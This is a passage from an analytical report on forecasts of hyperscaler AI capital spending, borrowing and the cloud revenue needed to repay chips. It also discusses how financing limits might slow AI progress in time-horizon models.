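Most forecasters expect capex to keep growing quickly in 2027, though by less than 70%, and many expect it to level off afterwards. Fitzgerald considers capex of $1 trillion likely in 2027 for the four larger companies. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers the usual five companies and SpaceX. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives analysts' average estimates up to 2030.

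Two other forecasts cover larger groups of companies. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's October forecast for the five hyperscalers and four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) reports a November forecast by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which covers eight companies, not the four in the headline.

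| Capex forecast, $ billion | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | 4 | 720–740 | About 1,000 | |
| Vanguard, consensus | Hyperscalers | 777 | 1,100 | 1,200, 1,100 and 1,200 in 2028–2030 |
| S&P Global Ratings | 6 | | Over 1,300 | Slower growth from 2028 |
| TrendForce | 9 | 957 | Over 1,500 | |
| Morgan Stanley | 8 | | 1,641 | 1,760 in 2028 |

Much of the spread in spending forecasts comes from which companies they include. The forecasts differ less on growth. The consensus for 2027 is 42%, and TrendForce forecasts about 60%. Morgan Stanley expects growth of only 7% in 2028 and warns that new requirements for data-centre developers could delay some construction until 2029.

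If spending followed the consensus forecast and compute per dollar kept improving at 49% a year, new compute would still grow by a factor of about 2.1 in 2027, 1.6 in 2028 and 1.4 in 2029.

S&P expects all six companies to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. That forecast looks too pessimistic for 2026, at least for Microsoft, which still had a comfortable surplus by its own measure in the third quarter of 2026. Brill's firm, Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach its lowest point in 2027, at about −$200 billion, and to turn positive by 2029. Brill also cites a projection that their EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, and expects their borrowing needs to start falling in 2028.

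A rough calculation comes close to Invesco's path. It assumes that operating cash flow starts at $700 billion in 2026 and grows 30% a year, while capex follows the consensus. Free cash flow is then −$190 billion in 2027, about −$20 billion in 2028 and $440 billion in 2029. If operating cash flow grows only 23% a year, free cash flow is −$240 billion, −$140 billion and $200 billion in those years, so the companies still return to surplus by 2029.

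The recovery therefore depends mainly on capex levelling off. If capex instead grew 20% a year after 2027, the companies would still have a deficit in 2029 of about $50 billion with the faster cash-flow growth or $280 billion with the slower.

S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and capex growth will moderate in 2028, as companies earn more from AI. Spending could also level off because lenders refuse to finance further growth, though cash flow would probably be weaker in that case. A forecast of flat spending therefore doesn't show whether financing will be the limit unless the forecaster also explains why spending stops growing.

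### Forecasts of borrowing

Borrowing has been harder to predict than capital spending. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, by the credit research firm CreditSights, put the five companies' capex for the year at about $750 billion, close to the $777 billion that analysts now expect. But it forecast only about $93 billion in dollar bond sales, and the companies had sold almost twice that by the end of October.

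A small error in forecast cash flow or capex produces a large error in the difference between them. Companies can also borrow before they need the money, as Alphabet did in 2026, so high bond sales in one year may reduce the need for them in the next.

Morgan Stanley's forecast covers a much broader category, AI-related debt worldwide. In June 2026, the bank expected more than $570 billion of this debt to be issued that year, over twice the 2025 total, according to Japan Herald's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*.

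Several banks expect the hyperscalers to borrow less in the American bond market in 2027, even as their capex rises. 中财网's *AI巨头2027年大幅减发美债 债券投资者迎来重要转机* (2026), a Chinese report from early December, lists three forecasts. Citi expects sales of dollar bonds to fall more than 10%, and Barclays expects total supply to fall 12.3%. Bank of America, which includes loans and short-term commercial paper, expects a fall of nearly 20%.

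Those forecasts fit Invesco's $200 billion deficit better than the $330 billion gap implied by Epoch AI's trends. If the five companies' bond sales in all currencies fell 15% from the $296 billion that Goldman Sachs had counted by early November, the companies would still raise about $250 billion. That would cover Invesco's deficit and leave some money for dividends and maturing debt.

Companies may also turn to other markets. 中财网 reports that Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible bonds in the first week of December. Investors can exchange such bonds for shares if the share price rises far enough, so they usually accept a lower interest rate. By then, about 60% of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2026 had lost money for their buyers, and their credit spreads had widened by an average of 23 basis points. A fall in bond sales in 2027 could therefore mean that the companies needed less money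 or that they were avoiding investors who were reluctant to buy more of their bonds. If spreads also widened and the companies cut their capex plans, investors' reluctance would be the more likely explanation.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters greatly underestimated hyperscalers' spending in 2026. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) predicted that eight large cloud companies would increase their spending by 24%. A month later, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised the forecast to 40%. In May 2026, when it also counted ByteDance, TrendForce (2026) raised its forecast again, from 61% to 79%. By October 2026, it expected growth of 106%.

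S&P's longer-term forecasts changed just as much. In the spring of 2026, it expected capex at the five companies to reach $1 trillion in 2029 and cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). By August, it expected capex to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027 and cash flow not to recover until 2029. S&P had added SpaceX to the group, but that explains only part of the increase.

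These forecasts were all based on the assumption that growth would soon slow, but the companies then raised their plans. The flat consensus forecast for 2028 to 2030 is based on the same assumption, so it may also be too low. But earlier forecasts being too low doesn't mean the next one will be, and the telecoms carriers' forecasts of demand were far too high.

Also, not all of the increase in spending paid for additional construction. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned capex in May to higher component prices. It expects revenue from AI servers to rise more than 90% in 2027, from about $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, but shipments to rise only about 36%. The average server would therefore cost about 40% more, partly because of more powerful chips and partly because memory is scarce. TrendForce also says suppliers are asking for advance payments, which bring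 spending forward without increasing the number of servers produced that year.

TrendForce estimates that memory will account for 47% of capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The direction of memory prices is not in doubt, but these shares are probably too high. Alphabet spent only about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 on all its servers and networking combined. In August, TrendForce forecast capex of $1.3 trillion for 2027, and 68% of that is about $880 billion, nearly as much as it forecast for the AI servers that would contain much of the memory.

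The price rises reduce how much compute each dollar of capex buys. If capex grew 106% in 2026 and new compute grew by a factor of 2.5, compute per dollar of capex rose only about 21%. This estimate is crude because capex includes buildings and advance payments, but it suggests that the companies needed more money in 2026 to stay on the same compute trend.

### How forecasts of AI progress treat money

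In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether developers could keep training ever larger AI systems until 2030. It examined four limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays when many chips exchange results. It concluded that growth could probably continue to the end of the decade if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI treated money mainly as a matter of willingness, which was reasonable when the largest builders still paid for nearly everything from operating cash flow.

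Epoch AI addressed financing more directly in later work, warning in May 2026 that rapid capex growth was not guaranteed after that year. Its August study concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's build-out. Both conclusions can hold, because a lender who will finance $50 billion for one developer can't necessarily finance an industry that more than doubles its spending every year.

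Compute for the largest training runs has also grown fivefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for compute from new chips. Developers have made up the difference by devoting a larger share of the available chips to a single run and by training for longer. Neither can continue indefinitely, so training runs should eventually grow at about the same rate as the industry's chip purchases and depend on the same budgets.

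*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities, as measured by time horizon. This measure comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a person needs to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

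Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute E of their own:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over the same years, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If a developer's compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

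Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI systems would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI systems would reach those milestones later, when compute growth has already slowed.

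As a check, the researchers compared systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Systems in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so the model predicts a straight-line relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and tests. The line flattened somewhat for the largest systems, though less so after correcting for how efficiently each family used its compute. The researchers consider these results consistent with the model but not decisive.

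The model's most debatable assumption is that progress in algorithms depends on compute alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, also predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat, but that companies will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It adds that AI systems will probably automate much of AI research once they can handle tasks of tens of hours. If AI researchers can achieve more with the same chips, a shortage of financing would slow progress less than the model implies.

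The user supplies this model's spending path. The researchers use the same identity as before to convert OpenAI's spending into compute at the historical rate of improvement, and do not examine whether anyone will lend the money. Their results show what a financing limit would do, but not how likely one is.

### The revenue needed to repay the chips

Chips that cost $100 billion and last five years must earn about $26 billion a year, after running costs such as electricity and staff, to give investors a 10% return:

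yearly earnings = 100 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) = 26.4

The chips must earn about $26 billion a year for five years, or $132 billion in total, to recover the original $100 billion outlay and cover $32 billion in financing costs. If they last only three years, they must earn $40 billion a year.

In *The 12x Bet on AI*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) did a similar calculation in March for the $431 billion he expected hyperscalers to spend on AI that year. If the equipment lasts five years, interest is 5% and 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs, the equipment needs $180 billion of revenue a year. He put the hyperscalers' AI revenue at $35 billion, about a fifth of that. If the equipment lasted only three years, it would need $276 billion a year.

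AI revenue has grown a great deal since. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Together they take in almost $100 billion a year. They pay much of that to hyperscalers to rent computers, so adding their revenue to cloud revenue would count that money twice.

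Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 王, or $440 billion at an annual rate. Their respective growth rates of 39%, 48% and 103% imply that this annual rate rose by about $157 billion, or 56%, in twelve months.

Alphabet, Microsoft and AWS plan about $517 billion of capex for 2026, if AWS accounts for two-thirds of Amazon's total. The next table shows how much additional revenue they would need to pay for it. It assumes Epoch AI's split between equipment and buildings, a 15-year life for the buildings, a 10% return and Tunguz's 60 cents on the dollar.

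| Life of the chips | Earnings needed after running costs, $ billion a year | Extra revenue needed, $ billion a year | Growth needed from $440 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 115 | 190 | 43% |
| Three years | 164 | 273 | 62% |

If chips last five years, the cloud businesses could pay for 2026's building while growing more slowly than they did last year, but they would have to grow faster than last year if chips last only three. If capex then grows 42% in 2027, as the consensus forecasts, cloud revenue would have to grow another 43% to pay for that year's building, assuming a five-year chip life.

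The companies themselves expect about this much growth. Amazon thinks AWS can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Microsoft expects Azure to grow 49% to 50% in the last quarter of 2026. Microsoft also had $677 billion in contracted sales that it had not yet delivered, 73% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026. If rental prices stay high, older chips should stay profitable for longer, which supports the five-year assumption. The test also leaves out any value that Alphabet and Microsoft get from using their own AI in search, advertising and office software.

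A sceptic can answer that part of the growth has little to do with AI or can't recur at the same rate. Cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and software, and Google Cloud's now includes sales of complete TPU systems. Some of that revenue depends on investors continuing to fund OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly unchanged between September and November, according to the Fortune article, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Growth of more than 40% becomes harder each year, because the three businesses would need to add about $190 billion of revenue in the first year and $270 billion in the second.

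The evidence for 2026 favours the optimist, because cloud revenue grew faster than the five-year case requires. The sceptic has a stronger case about 2028 and later, when the required revenue depends on customers who have not yet signed contracts. In an earlier outlook for IT spending, S&P described how disappointment might spread, according to iStart's *S&P casts doubt over AI monetisation*. Businesses that saw little benefit from AI would reconsider their projects, cloud companies would slow their expansion, and credit markets might "no longer support unlimited infrastructure financing". In that sequence, lenders would withdraw only after customers had started to, and cheaper borrowing would do little to restore demand for new data centres.
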